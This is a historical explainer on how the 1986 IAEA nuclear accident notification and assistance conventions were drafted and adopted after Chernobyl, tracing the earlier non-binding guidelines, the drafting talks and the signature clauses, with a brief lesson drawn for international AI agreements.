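# How the 1986 Nuclear Accident Conventions Were Drafted and Adopted in Four Months, and What This Suggests for AI Agreements

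## The two treaties, the agency and the accident

Governments adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents, the Early Notification Convention and the Assistance Convention, in Vienna on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Early Notification Convention obliges a state to tell others about a nuclear accident that may affect them. The Assistance Convention sets the terms on which states ask for and give help after an accident. Government experts wrote both texts in four weeks at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear energy organisation within the United Nations system.

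Both treaties remain in force. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, and its page *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lists 128. Nearly all are states, but a few are international organisations such as the World Health Organization.

### What each treaty requires

Under Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state must report an accident when three conditions are met. The accident must involve a facility or activity under the state's jurisdiction or control, such as a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste store or a shipment of nuclear fuel. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another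 State", a phrase the treaty does not define. States do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but they may choose to.

Once the conditions hold, the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the IAEA, the countries that the release may physically affect. The first message covers the fact of the accident, its nature, its time and, "where appropriate", its exact location. The state must then promptly send whatever information it has on the facility, the assumed cause, the composition, quantity and effective height of the release, the weather, monitoring results, and any protective measures outside the site. It must update this information as the emergency develops and, as far as reasonably practicable, answer questions from affected parties. Each party must also keep a contact point open at all hours. The IAEA passes the notification on, including to threatened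 countries that never joined the treaty.

The Assistance Convention requires parties to respond to requests for help, but not to provide it. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state that needs help may ask any other party, the IAEA or another international organisation, wherever the accident began. A party that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, and then reply. Parties must also tell the IAEA in advance, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could make available. Most of the rest of the treaty sets default rules for how help is given. The requesting state directs the work on its own territory, gives foreign personnel certain legal immunities and takes over most claims for damage that the helpers cause. The helping state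 may work for free or ask to have its costs reimbursed. States can exempt themselves from the rules on immunities and claims when they join.

Neither treaty covers the operational safety of reactors or the prevention of accidents, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. The treaties contain no design standards and no inspections. Some governments wanted both. A draft resolution in IAEA (1986) papers asked states to consider binding safety standards for new and existing plants, preferably with checks by the agency's own specialists. GAO reports that the United States and other countries with nuclear power answered that safety was a national responsibility. The treaties also give a foreign farmer no claim for a contaminated crop, because the compensation rules in the Assistance Convention cover only harm that occurs while help is being given.

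### The agency and the steps of a treaty

The IAEA had no power to order any of this. It can do only what its member states approve, and they choose whether to follow its safety standards. GAO reported that when the agency surveyed members with nuclear power programmes in 1983, only nine of those that replied had officially endorsed the standards or used them as a regulatory requirement.

Three parts of the agency had a role in the 1986 conventions. The Secretariat is its permanent staff, led by a Director General, then Hans Blix of Sweden. The Board of Governors is a smaller group of member states that directs the agency's work between meetings of the full membership. All members sit in the General Conference, which the chairman of the drafting talks called the agency's "supreme policy-making organ". The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological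 Protection* (1986), which contains the drafters' report, shows how the three divided the work. On 21 May the Board decided to convene an expert group. The Secretariat prepared first drafts, and experts from 62 member states negotiated over them from 21 July to 15 August. The Board then passed the results to a special session of the General Conference, which adopted them.

Adoption by the Conference fixed the wording but did not bind any state. Each government then had to choose whether to join. The usual next step is signature by a representative with formal authority to sign. The IAEA's *Action by States Following the Adoption of Conventions* (1986) told delegations that those with this authority could sign immediately after adoption, in Vienna's Hofburg palace.

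The legal effect of a signature varies from treaty to treaty. Often it only announces an intention, and the state gives its "consent to be bound", meaning that it accepts the treaty as law, by ratifying it later, once its parliament or another domestic authority has approved. Under the 1986 treaties, a signature counted as consent unless the state signed subject to ratification. Argentina's expert complained in the IAEA record that "mere silence" would create rights and obligations, which was something of a novelty. The United States signed both treaties subject to ratification on the first day, and its Senate had still not ratified them when GAO reported.

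A treaty enters into force, becoming law for the states that have consented to it, when it meets a condition in its own text. The Early Notification Convention needed only three consenting states and a wait of thirty days. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway consented by signature on 26 September (United Nations, 1986), so the treaty entered into force on 27 October. The Assistance Convention followed on 26 February 1987. For a state that joins later, the Early Notification Convention takes effect thirty days after that state consents. Governments that wanted to act sooner could declare provisional application, a promise to follow the treaty before it was in force for them.

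### Why a release concerns other states

Before Chernobyl, governments had accepted few binding international commitments on nuclear safety, although international safety rules had long existed for aircraft and ships. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) explains the difference by noting that aircraft and ships move between countries, while a power plant stays within one state's jurisdiction, so its safety looked like that state's own business.

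A large release of radioactive material spreads beyond the plant. At Chernobyl, burning debris and hot gases lifted the material high into the air, and air currents carried it away as gas and dust. Most of it came down in the Soviet Union, but GAO noted significant amounts in central and northern Europe. Rain brings such particles to the ground, so contamination depends on the weather as well as on distance. On 27 April, rain fell over parts of Sweden while the wind blew from the south-east, according to the Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. *The Chernobyl Accident*, Malone's law-journal study of state responsibility for nuclear pollution, reports that by 6 May small amounts of radioactivity had crossed the Pacific and reached much of the United States.

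People downwind can do a good deal to protect themselves, but much of it works only if done early. Authorities can test the air and soil, keep cows off fresh grass, hold back milk and hand out iodine tablets, which keep the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine if taken shortly before or soon after exposure. In 1986 the response was a scramble. Malone describes mothers in Poland fighting over iodine for their children, bans on milk from grass-fed cows, and a European Community ban on fresh food from Eastern Europe. The need to act early helps explain the long list of data in the Early Notification Convention, which includes the height of a release and the local weather. A forecaster in the next country needs both to work out where the cloud will go.

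A country without a nuclear industry can still face this risk. Luxembourg had no nuclear installations in 1986, but according to the IAEA record, its expert pointed out that one of the world's largest nuclear power plants stood close to its border.

### 26 to 28 April 1986

The accident began with a test during a scheduled shutdown of Chernobyl's fourth reactor. The operators wanted to find out whether a turbine generator could briefly supply electricity during a power failure, until the diesel generators took over. According to GAO, they withdrew most of the control rods and switched off important safety systems. They could not stabilise the reactor, and at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April its power surged. Two explosions within seconds destroyed the core and part of the building. Air reached the graphite inside, which caught fire and burned or smouldered for at least a week.

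On Sunday 27 April the Soviet authorities evacuated Pripyat, the nearby town where the plant's workers lived, but they had still told no foreign government about the accident. The evacuation shows that they knew the accident was serious when they kept silent, even if they did not yet know how far the fallout would travel.

News of the accident came out through Sweden. On Monday 28 April, an employee's shoes set off a radiation detector at the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm. The Kyiv Post puts this at half past seven in the morning, while *Deadly Meltdown* (Greenwald, 1986), a Time magazine report, puts the first warning at nine. The managers suspected their own reactors and sent around 800 people away from the site. By about half past three that afternoon, the Swedes had established that Forsmark was not the source, according to a chronology from the anti-nuclear group WISE International.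 Finland was also finding raised levels, and RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that radioactivity in Norway was six times the norm. A telephone call from Moscow would have spared Sweden most of a working day spent searching for a fault at home.

Time reported that Soviet officials maintained for six hours that nothing had gone wrong. Then at 9 p.m., nearly 68 hours after the explosion, a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement. (WISE International puts the announcement on Radio Moscow at 8 p.m.) The statement named the plant and acknowledged that a reactor had been damaged, adding that measures were being taken, victims were receiving aid and a government commission was at work. It did not give the time of the accident or mention a release of radioactivity. One Western diplomat told UPI (1986) that the phrasing "almost certainly indicated that the death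 toll was high".

Requests for help were just as improvised. About four days after the accident, Soviet citizens on the IAEA's staff unofficially approached American colleagues about getting large quantities of a plastic film that crews could spray on the ground to hold radioactive material in place. According to GAO, the Americans gave them the name and address of a US company, and the Soviets reportedly bought the film.

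### Did the Soviet Union have a duty to warn?

No multilateral treaty then in force obliged the Soviet Union to tell its neighbours. According to the IAEA record, Sweden's expert made this point at the August drafting meeting, observing that parties to the Early Notification Convention would accept binding obligations of a type new to multilateral agreements. Some bilateral agreements existed, and the Nordic countries had agreed in 1963 to help one another after radiation accidents, but the Soviet Union was not part of that arrangement. The IAEA had also issued non-binding guidelines in 1985 on which events to report across borders, but the Soviet Union did not follow them.

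Even without a treaty, states can owe each other duties under customary international law, the rules that arise from general practice which governments regard as legally required. In August 1986, Australia's expert argued that the new treaties merely built on "existing principles of international law regarding good faith and neighbourliness", and referred to a customary duty to notify. On that view, the Soviet Union had already broken the law in April.

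Australia had respectable legal authority on its side, and Malone reviews the main precedents. In the Trail Smelter case, an arbitration between the United States and Canada that ended in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Albania had known of the minefield and failed to warn the ships, and the court based the duty to warn on general principles, not a treaty. Under Principle 21 of the 1972 Stockholm Declaration, a UN statement on the environment, states must also ensure that activities under their control do not harm areas beyond their borders.

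One can fairly infer from these precedents that a government which knows of a grave danger heading for its neighbours must warn them, but none of the precedents concerned a nuclear accident. *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*, a Los Angeles Times article from May 1986, cites specialists who saw crucial differences between the older cases and Chernobyl, though they were discussing compensation rather than warning. The chairman of the drafting talks was also careful, saying that the treaties were not meant to reduce any obligations "that may already exist". The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a duty of timely notification, but it came after Chernobyl and the two treaties, so it is weak evidence of what customary law required in 1986.

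Australia was probably right, then, that some duty to warn existed, but that duty was of little practical use to Sweden on 28 April. Customary law did not establish how serious a release had to be, what the warning should contain or which office should receive it, and Malone found that enforcement of the rules on cross-border pollution depended on the cooperation of the states concerned. The Early Notification Convention specified what a warning should contain and provided for contact points, but it used an undefined phrase to set how serious a release had to be.

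Governments had passed up the chance to write such treaties earlier in the decade, but in the summer of 1986 they wrote two in a month. The participants did not all stress the same cause. Ireland's expert spoke of how forcefully Chernobyl had awakened governments. Australia's praised the "invaluable" drafts that the Secretariat had ready. Austria's found the compromise "somewhat disappointing", which suggests that governments may have agreed quickly because the texts demanded little. Anyone who hopes to move as fast in another field, including AI, needs to work out whether the shock, the prepared drafts, the modest content or some combination of them made the speed possible.

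## Why governments chose guidelines over a treaty, 1981 to 1985

In 1981 the United States proposed a binding convention on emergency help after nuclear accidents. The IAEA instead published two sets of non-binding guidelines, on assistance in 1984 and on notification in 1985.

The idea of arranging help in advance was older than the American proposal. According to *Multilateral conventions*, Watanabe's overview in the IAEA's bulletin, the agency already had a plan in 1959 for getting help to any member state after an accident with radioactive material. The Nordic agreement of 1963 was between Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the IAEA. An expert committee then drafted model agreements for other states, and the agency circulated them in 1967 with the Board's endorsement. From 1977, pairs of European countries began signing agreements on speedy notification, exchange of information and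 mutual help. All the agreements Watanabe mentions from these years were European.

### The American proposal and the objections

The United States wanted a single convention setting the legal terms on which any country could help any other. GAO's *International Response To Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), an audit finished seven months before Chernobyl, records the State Department's reasons.

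The main problem was liability. If foreign engineers advised a reactor operator on how to bring a damaged plant under control, and following the advice harmed people nearby, those people might sue the engineers, or the company or government that sent them. State Department officials doubted that anyone would send help abroad without a guarantee against such claims. They also worried that local authorities might tax the helpers' equipment, or that claimants might get a court to seize it as security for a later judgment. Governments also had to decide who would command the foreign teams and who would pay them. They could try to settle all this after an accident, but the officials expected the bargaining to delay the help.

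The United States had a clear interest in the proposed terms, because they would mostly protect the country giving help and it expected to be that country. Most of the world's nuclear plants used American designs, so GAO expected other countries to turn to the United States after a major accident. The State Department thought regional agreements like the Nordic one would not be enough, because some regions lacked the resources to deal with a major accident.

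Support also came from outside the United States. At the General Conference of September 1981, a delegate, apparently Poland's, called it important to draft an international agreement on nuclear safety and mutual emergency help. According to the IAEA record, the delegate said such an agreement would raise public confidence in nuclear energy.

Other governments resisted. Some European governments doubted that a convention was needed. Some countries worried about contingent liabilities, which are obligations to pay only if a particular event occurs. GAO does not explain this objection, but a government that signed would presumably have been promising to cover costs and claims of a size nobody could estimate. Another obstacle was the time and effort that negotiation and ratification would take.

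Many states also objected that a convention would intrude on matters within their domestic jurisdiction, such as the regulation of nuclear safety. This objection is harder to understand, because a treaty on assistance would apply only after an accident, and only when a government asked for help. The State Department did not share the worry, but its list of unsettled legal questions included whether a country that had an accident had a duty to notify others. A government could reasonably suspect that talks that began with liability for visiting engineers would move on to what its plants must report, and to whom.

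It is difficult to tell which objection mattered most. GAO relied largely on American officials, whose side had lost the argument, and it does not name any of the governments that objected. GAO emphasises liability and delay in its chapter, while the State Department singles out domestic jurisdiction in its letter in the appendix.

### The compromise of 1982

The two sides settled on a study. On 24 February 1982 the Board of Governors adopted a resolution from the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States. The Board asked the Director General to convene experts from any member state that wished to send them, to consider "the most appropriate means of responding to the need for mutual assistance". This wording allowed for a treaty but did not commit anyone to one.

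Most governments recognized that they might need outside help. Answering an IAEA questionnaire in 1982, 44 of 56 countries said they might require it for a serious nuclear accident on their territory. The other 12 thought their own resources would be adequate, though some expected to need help in certain large accidents. *The Agency's role in emergency planning and preparedness for nuclear accidents*, an article by IAEA staff members Collins and Emmerson, adds that even advanced countries with many reactors could be hard-pressed.

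These answers supported the American case less than they might seem to. The 44 countries had said that they might need help, but not that they needed a treaty to get it. Foreign specialists had worked on the recovery at Three Mile Island, the American plant damaged in 1979, without any global convention. The IAEA also advised countries to rely on themselves at first, since substantial resources from abroad would take two or three days to arrive. Governments could arguably use those days to agree on terms. But the same officials would also be trying to control the accident, and IAEA experts warned that legal problems could distract them.

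The study group met in Vienna from 28 June to 2 July 1982, with 54 experts from 31 member states and two international organisations. According to GAO, they "adopted the substance of U.S. positions" but advised against a convention for now, because drafting one and getting governments to accept it could take considerable time. They instead recommended an information circular, which the IAEA uses to send texts to its members.

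By the summer of 1982 the experts broadly agreed on what the terms of assistance should be, but disagreed about whether to make them law. Their agreement may overstate what their governments would have accepted in a treaty, since experts can accept a generous liability clause more easily when they know it will not be binding. Still, later drafters would not have to start by working out what a treaty should contain.

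The Board approved the recommendation on 18 September. Three days later Blix told the General Conference that one proposal was a draft agreement that countries could use as a model for bilateral or regional deals. In the same speech, published in the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1983), he said that rigid international safety standards might be harder to agree on than "mere recommendations" and might fall behind the technology. He was talking about standards for plants, not terms for emergency help, but his point about the difficulty of agreeing on binding texts applied just as well to the convention.

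The American delegate spoke at the same meeting and ended with a list of six tasks for the agency and its members. The list covered nuclear safeguards, the spread of nuclear weapons, and related questions of security and public understanding, but not emergency assistance. The United States may have pressed harder for the convention in private, but it did not treat it as a priority in public.

### Two sets of guidelines

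Collins and Emmerson describe two main tasks that came out of the 1982 meeting. One was to write down terms for emergency assistance, and the other was to work out what special planning neighbouring countries needed when an accident in one might affect another. The IAEA gave each task to a separate group of experts.

The assistance group met first, from 25 to 29 April 1983, with participants from 22 member states and three international organisations. It finished its text in those five days, and the IAEA published it in January 1984 as *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident*. The notification group met in May 1984, with 19 member states taking part. The IAEA published *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* in January 1985.

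In the nearly three years since the Board's resolution, the experts had spent little time negotiating. The two meetings that produced the assistance guidelines lasted ten days in total. Most of the remaining time was spent waiting between the usual steps of an international organisation, in which one group reports, the Board approves the report months later, and the next group meets the year after.

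The assistance guidelines already resembled a treaty. Short numbered sections dealt with command of the operation, contact points, confidential information, costs, liability, legal immunities, equipment and the ending of assistance. The last section provided for arbitration at either side's request if talks failed to settle a dispute. A technical annex described the help a country might need, from meteorologists and health physicists to helicopters and handheld radiation detectors. The visible difference was that the experts had written "should" almost everywhere a treaty would have "shall".

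### What "non-binding" meant in practice

No government signed or ratified either text. The foreword to the assistance guidelines offers them to member states for use "as they deem suitable". Accepting or using them did not oblige a state to request, accept, offer or provide help, and states could vary any provision.

Governments could still give the guidelines legal force, and the experts of 1982 had two ways of doing so in mind. Two neighbouring countries could copy the terms into their own agreement, which would bind both. Or, after an accident, the affected government and one willing to help could agree that the terms would apply to that assistance operation.

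The State Department planned to make the second use its policy. It told GAO that American agencies should help a foreign country only if that country first accepted the terms in the guidelines, which would leave American interests "fully protected". The United States had already proposed using the guidelines this way in one case. This arrangement was nearly as good as a treaty for a country that expected to send help. It was worse for the country with the accident, which would have to accept the liability terms during the emergency or go without American help. It also could do nothing for a third country downwind that had received no warning.

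The notification guidelines were even less demanding. Under them, neighbouring states "may wish to consider entering into" arrangements with each other. The experts' advice on which events to report applied within those arrangements, so two countries without one had not promised to notify each other.

A common complaint after the April 1986 accident, made by GAO among others, was that the Soviet Union had failed to follow the IAEA's guidelines on notification. The Soviet Union had acted against their purpose, but the guidelines recommended that neighbouring states agree to notify one another, and a state with no such agreement had no specific undertaking to break. Finland and the Soviet Union concluded an agreement on early notification in January 1987, nine months after the accident.

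The assistance guidelines seem to have produced few agreements either. GAO found that by April 1987 states had negotiated no such agreements by or through the IAEA, although some may have used the text without involving the agency. Countries could also arrange help in other ways. When South Korea renewed its safety arrangement with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, the commission agreed to give assistance after an accident, which could include technical advice and a team of experts.

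A GAO official told a US Senate subcommittee on 8 May 1986 that the assistance guidelines were "informational and not binding on any country", and so "there is still a gap" (Mendelowitz, 1986, *International Response to Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns*).

### How far the Soviet Union took part

The evidence on the Soviet role appears to conflict. The foreword to the notification guidelines lists the Soviet Union among the 19 member states at the May 1984 meeting. The assistance guidelines list it among the 31 at the 1982 study meeting, but give only the number of states, not their names, for the April 1983 drafting session. Yet an IAEA official told GAO after Chernobyl that the Soviets "did not actively participate in drafting either of the guidelines".

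The lists and the official's account can both be true, because the lists cover "experts and observers" together, and a country could appear on one because it had sent somebody to listen. The lists are good evidence that Soviet representatives attended in 1982 and 1984, but they don't record what those representatives contributed. The only source on that is the official, whom GAO does not name and who spoke when the Soviet failure to warn other countries was already notorious. Most likely, the Soviet Union attended at least two of the three meetings and did little at them. It could not plausibly have claimed ignorance of the results, since the IAEA published both sets of guidelines in Russian.

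The Soviet Union did cooperate on some nuclear safety matters in these years. In 1983 it agreed to join the IAEA's new system for sharing reports of safety problems at power plants. That September, at a meeting between the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, it disclosed a serious accident for the first time, a 1982 fire at a plant in Soviet Armenia that had knocked out power and safety controls.

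The United States, meanwhile, was holding back from the same voluntary reporting system, although it had proposed a binding treaty on assistance. American officials doubted that they would get much information back and wanted assurance that the Soviet bloc would contribute something useful. They also did not want to duplicate the system that Western countries already ran through the Nuclear Energy Agency.

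GAO attributes the early doubts about the convention to "some European nations" and the later ones to many states. It attributes none to Moscow, so Soviet passivity does not explain why the convention failed.

### The outlook in 1985

In comments sent to GAO on 6 May 1985, the State Department wrote that its efforts from 1981 to 1984 had made clear that the international community was not ready to negotiate a global convention. It saw "no prospect of an imminent change in this situation" and said the United States should not try again at present. In its view, a convention would not give the country better terms than the guidelines already did.

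The department objected to what it read as a conclusion in GAO's draft that the United States should start negotiating a convention. GAO replied in a note that the draft contained no such conclusion. In the final report, GAO made no recommendations but observed that it would seem to be in the country's interest to remove obstacles to American help before an accident happened.

By then the treaty had lost its main sponsor, the United States. It had obtained most of the wording it wanted and had found a way to insist on that wording case by case, so it had little reason to keep working on a convention that others did not want. The department's forecast was sensible given the previous four years, but in its letter the department did not consider how a large accident might change other governments' views.

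The forecast remained accurate for about a year. In May 1986, twelve days after the explosion at Chernobyl, Mendelowitz testified to the senators that countries which had opposed a convention might be reconsidering, and that the United States might usefully raise the subject again.

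## From the accident to open treaties, May to October 1986

Several governments were already asking for treaties when Mendelowitz spoke to the senators on 8 May. Two weeks later the Board of Governors ordered the drafts.

### Who asked for treaties

Australia was among the first countries to call for new agreements. Its expert later told the August drafting meeting that his country had played a major role in launching the negotiations in early May and in bringing them to the Board. According to the IAEA record, Australia proposed two agreements from the start, one on notification and one on emergency help, and wanted both to be as comprehensive as possible. These matched the two sets of guidelines the agency had already published.

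The leaders of the Group of Seven, the large Western industrial countries and Japan, met in Tokyo that same week. They called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents and also defended nuclear power. According to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), Blix later recalled their view that nuclear power, "properly managed", would go on producing a growing share of the world's electricity. The two positions were connected, because governments that meant to keep their reactors running had to reassure a frightened public.

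On 7 May Belgium's foreign minister, Leo Tindemans, put a proposal to the European Community. The IAEA record of Belgium's later account lists his government's concerns, starting with the lack of any organised exchange of information between countries. On 15 May the Austrian chancellor, Fred Sinowatz, called in parliament for the rapid conclusion of conventions on both notification and assistance.

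West Germany concentrated on arranging meetings between governments. Chancellor Helmut Kohl suggested one to examine the accident and the safety of nuclear plants everywhere, and Austria's expert credited West Germany with urging special sessions of both the Board and the General Conference. Denmark set out what it wanted from a notification agreement in a memorandum that went to every IAEA member before the Board's June meeting. In August, the Danish expert said that the finished draft did not reflect all of the memorandum.

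### Why the Soviet Union backed the treaties

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, first spoke publicly about the accident on 14 May, after 18 days of silence, according to Time's *Soviet Union Gorbachev Goes on the Offensive*. He insisted that Moscow had released the details as fast as it learned them. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Says the 'Worst Is Over,' Blasts West 'Lies'* reported that he also called Western news coverage and government statements "a mountain of lies".

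In the same speech, Gorbachev made four proposals, which the American embassy in Moscow summarised for Washington the next day in a cable now in the Reagan Library's *Gorbachev Speeches* (1986). He proposed an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy, with a system for notifying accidents and arrangements for assistance; a special conference in Vienna to discuss it; a stronger IAEA; and more involvement by the United Nations and its health and environment bodies. The White House replied within hours that his suggestions deserved "the most serious consideration", according to the Reagan Library (1986). It also strongly supported prompt reporting of accidents and objected to his charges against the West.

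The embassy's summary does not mention a treaty. Gorbachev raised the idea in a letter to the IAEA's Director General, *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev, General Secretary of the Central Committee*, which suggested that states could lay down their obligations in "a special international convention or conventions". He sent nearly the same text to Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, as a *Message of the General Secretary of the CPSU Central Committee* (1986) dated 31 May. The Board had ordered the drafts ten days earlier, and Gorbachev wrote that the Soviet side was still working out its own proposals. So he did not start the treaty process, but his support mattered a good deal, because a notification treaty without the Soviet Union would have left out the country whose silence had prompted it.

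The Soviet Union probably wanted such a treaty partly to repair its reputation. Western governments had reacted to its silence with confusion and anger, and the European Parliament had condemned that silence as unacceptable. GAO observed that this criticism became muted once the Soviet Union showed that it would cooperate and promised a full report on the accident in August. Moscow was also more comfortable discussing a treaty on what every state should do in future than discussing what it had failed to do in April. In his letter, Gorbachev counted 152 nuclear plant emergencies worldwide that had released radioactivity, which made Chernobyl one case among many. He also wanted to prevent "attempts at using nuclear accidents to heighten tension and mistrust" between states.

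The Soviet government also had a nuclear programme to protect. It planned to keep building plants until at least 2000, and Gorbachev had said that a world economy without nuclear power was impossible to imagine. The leaders in Tokyo had much the same interest in nuclear power.

Disarmament was another motive. The letter ends with an appeal for a ban on nuclear tests. Gorbachev argued that if an accident at a peaceful plant could become a disaster, people could imagine what nuclear weapons would do. This motive explains less than the others, because Moscow had suspended its own tests and begun pressing Washington to follow before Chernobyl, and it then accepted a treaty that imposed no duty to report tests.

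Gorbachev wrote this for foreign governments and a television audience, so it is weak evidence of what the Soviet leadership said in private. But the leadership's actions fit the first two motives fairly well. It gave foreign specialists a detailed account of the accident in August and signed both treaties on the first day.

The treaties did not require the Soviet Union to pay for damage from the April accident, either. West European governments estimated their losses, mainly from contaminated food, at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), the Soviet Union refused to consider compensation, arguing that the food restrictions had been unnecessary and that no international mechanism existed for deciding liability.

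### The Board's decision of 21 May

Twenty-five days after the explosion, the Board asked government experts to draft international agreements. This settled the form in advance, whereas in 1982 the Board had left the form of any arrangement to the experts, who chose guidelines.

The first agreement was to cover "early notification and comprehensive information about nuclear accidents with possible transboundary effects", as Italy's expert later quoted the Board's decision. The second would cover assistance. Experts argued over the wording in August, when some rejected a broader Italian proposal on notification as outside the mandate. Italy's expert replied that the Board had been deciding on a whole set of measures after Chernobyl, so nobody could treat its decision as a precise mandate.

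In June the Board also asked Blix to convene a special session of the General Conference, but it did not count on having treaties ready by then. According to the IAEA's provisional agenda, delegates would receive a report on the causes of the accident and papers on the agency's safety programme, but the Conference only "may have" the two draft agreements before it.

In the two months before the experts arrived, the Secretariat prepared a working draft of each treaty. The IAEA later reprinted both drafts in a volume with the 1984 assistance guidelines and the 1985 notification guidelines. The experts changed the drafts' titles from "agreement" to "convention" and also revised the texts. Chile's expert said that the final texts were more comprehensive than the Secretariat's and better reflected the delegations' interests. Austria's expert said that turning the guidelines into draft conventions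 had needed considerable political will.

### Four weeks in Vienna

The expert group met at the agency's headquarters from 21 July to 15 August. The IAEA report gives the attendance as 62 states and 10 international organisations, while GAO counts 56 states and 9 organisations. The IAEA figures are better because the report lists every participant by name, and the list matches its totals. GAO may have worked from an earlier list.

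Both counts are more than double the number of states at either of the meetings that had written the guidelines. All five nuclear-weapon states attended in 1986, as did Soviet Ukraine, which had its own seat. The organisations included the World Health Organization, the World Meteorological Organization and the Commission of the European Communities.

The group elected L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, the Dutch ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna, as its chairman. His three deputies came from Egypt, Brazil and East Germany, so the leadership included developing countries and the Soviet bloc as well as the West.

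Much of the negotiation took place in three working groups. Working Group A negotiated Article 1 of the notification treaty, which covers the accidents a state must report, and this proved the hardest question of the meeting. Working Group C's topics included reservations, which are statements by which a state excludes or changes a provision for itself. On the last morning, Group C agreed that neither treaty would have a general article on reservations, though specific articles, including those on liability and immunity, had their own opt-outs. Egypt's expert foresaw trouble with this because, where a treaty has no rule of its own, international law allows only reservations compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and the parties would have to agree on what that purpose was.

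By 13 August the two drafts were in their third revision. On the evening of 14 August the experts heard a report on Group A's efforts, with Article 1 still in dispute. The next morning, on the last day, several experts, including Iran's, asked van Gorkom to try once more. A deal on weapons accidents followed that day, and the final plenary meeting opened at 4:30 p.m. and ended by 6:25.

The experts adopted both texts by consensus. Van Gorkom asked whether they were prepared to approve the texts and nobody objected, which is much weaker than everyone agreeing. Iran's expert told the meeting that he had earlier threatened to block the result. Spain's expert had said repeatedly that his country would not join the notification treaty unless the others accepted its proposals, but he now gave way. Luxembourg's expert let the assistance treaty through while saying that his government was very unlikely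 to sign it. Italy's expert went furthest, saying that he could not join any consensus on when states had to report and that his government would reserve its position until September.

Objectors could do this because approving the draft at this stage committed no government. The experts were sending it to the Board, and Australia's experts pointed out that countries could not take formal positions until their governments had studied it. An expert who disliked a clause could put the complaint in the record, which van Gorkom attached to his report, and leave the decision to ministers.

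### From the Board to the signing table

The agency held its technical review of the accident from 25 to 29 August, starting ten days after the drafters finished. More than 500 specialists came to Vienna to hear the Soviet account and question it. According to the IAEA, the Board had asked for the results before its September meetings. The review was separate from the treaties, but it meant ministers would not have to spend the special session asking what had happened.

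On 22 September the Board took note of the two texts, commended them to member states and sent them to the General Conference. It did not change the wording, so "radiological safety significance", the phrase on which the duty to notify depends, remained undefined. Canada's expert had asked the Board to clarify the phrase, and the Swiss and Portuguese experts had made similar requests.

A day later the Board also forwarded a statement for the Conference to adopt, the IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), which national representatives in Vienna had prepared informally by 19 September. The draft already included the adoption of both treaties and the date they would open for signature, 26 September, so the representatives had arranged the outcome before most of the ministers arrived.

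The special session opened in the Hofburg palace on 24 September and began by suspending Rule 5, which required a special session to take place within 90 days of the Board's request. This one was slightly late because the Board wanted to hold it immediately before the annual regular session, which was due to open on 29 September. The Conference could have adopted the treaties at the regular session, so the special session saved only a few days. Its value was probably political, since it brought ministers to Vienna to deal only with nuclear safety.

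Not all the delegates were forgiving. The American delegate, John Herrington, read out a friendly message from President Reagan, but then said the session would have been unnecessary if one country had met its international responsibilities. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation and had headed the government commission on the accident, attributed the delay in April to a failure to understand the accident's scale and to realise that contamination would cross the border. He said his government was prepared to sign the notification treaty. The Soviet Union also presented a wider plan on 25 September, the IAEA's *Programme for Establishing an International Regime* (1986), which proposed, among other things, a new generation of safer reactors and a ban on military attacks on nuclear plants.

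Several countries tried to strengthen the notification treaty during the three days. The Conference kept the August text intact by passing their proposals to the Board for future discussion. On 26 September the 94 delegations present adopted both treaties by consensus. Blix told reporters that "this was the common denominator that was achievable today", according to the Los Angeles Times. Governments began signing the same day.

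### Four weeks, four months or five

Accounts of the episode give different figures for how long it took. The main figures are all correct, but they use different start and end dates.

| Period | Dates in 1986 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Accident to the Board's decision | 26 April to 21 May | 25 days |
| Drafting by the expert group | 21 July to 15 August | four weeks |
| Board's decision to adoption and first signatures | 21 May to 26 September | 128 days, just over four months |
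| Accident to adoption and first signatures | 26 April to 26 September | five months |
| Accident to the Early Notification Convention in force | 26 April to 27 October | six months |

The four-month figure is the fairest measure of how fast the IAEA produced the treaties because it includes the Secretariat's preparation and the Board's approval, which the four-week figure omits. The experts met for less than a quarter of the four months. None of the figures includes the work on the guidelines between 1982 and 1985, from which the drafters took much of their material.

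According to the IAEA record, Blix told the special session that the pace proved international organisations could produce results quickly.

### Clauses that let states join quickly

A treaty can be delayed for years after its adoption while governments wait for their parliaments and for one another. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which deals with theft and sabotage, opened for signature in 1980 and needed 21 ratifications. It was still not in force in September 1986, when Blix told the Conference that he hoped it soon would be.

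The drafters required only three states to join before each treaty could take effect, so a government that was ready hardly had to wait for others.

A plain signature counted as consent to be bound, so a government that already had the authority at home could commit its country on 26 September. A government that needed its parliament's approval could sign "subject to ratification" and ratify later. States that never signed could still join either treaty by accession, a single step with the same effect as signing and ratifying.

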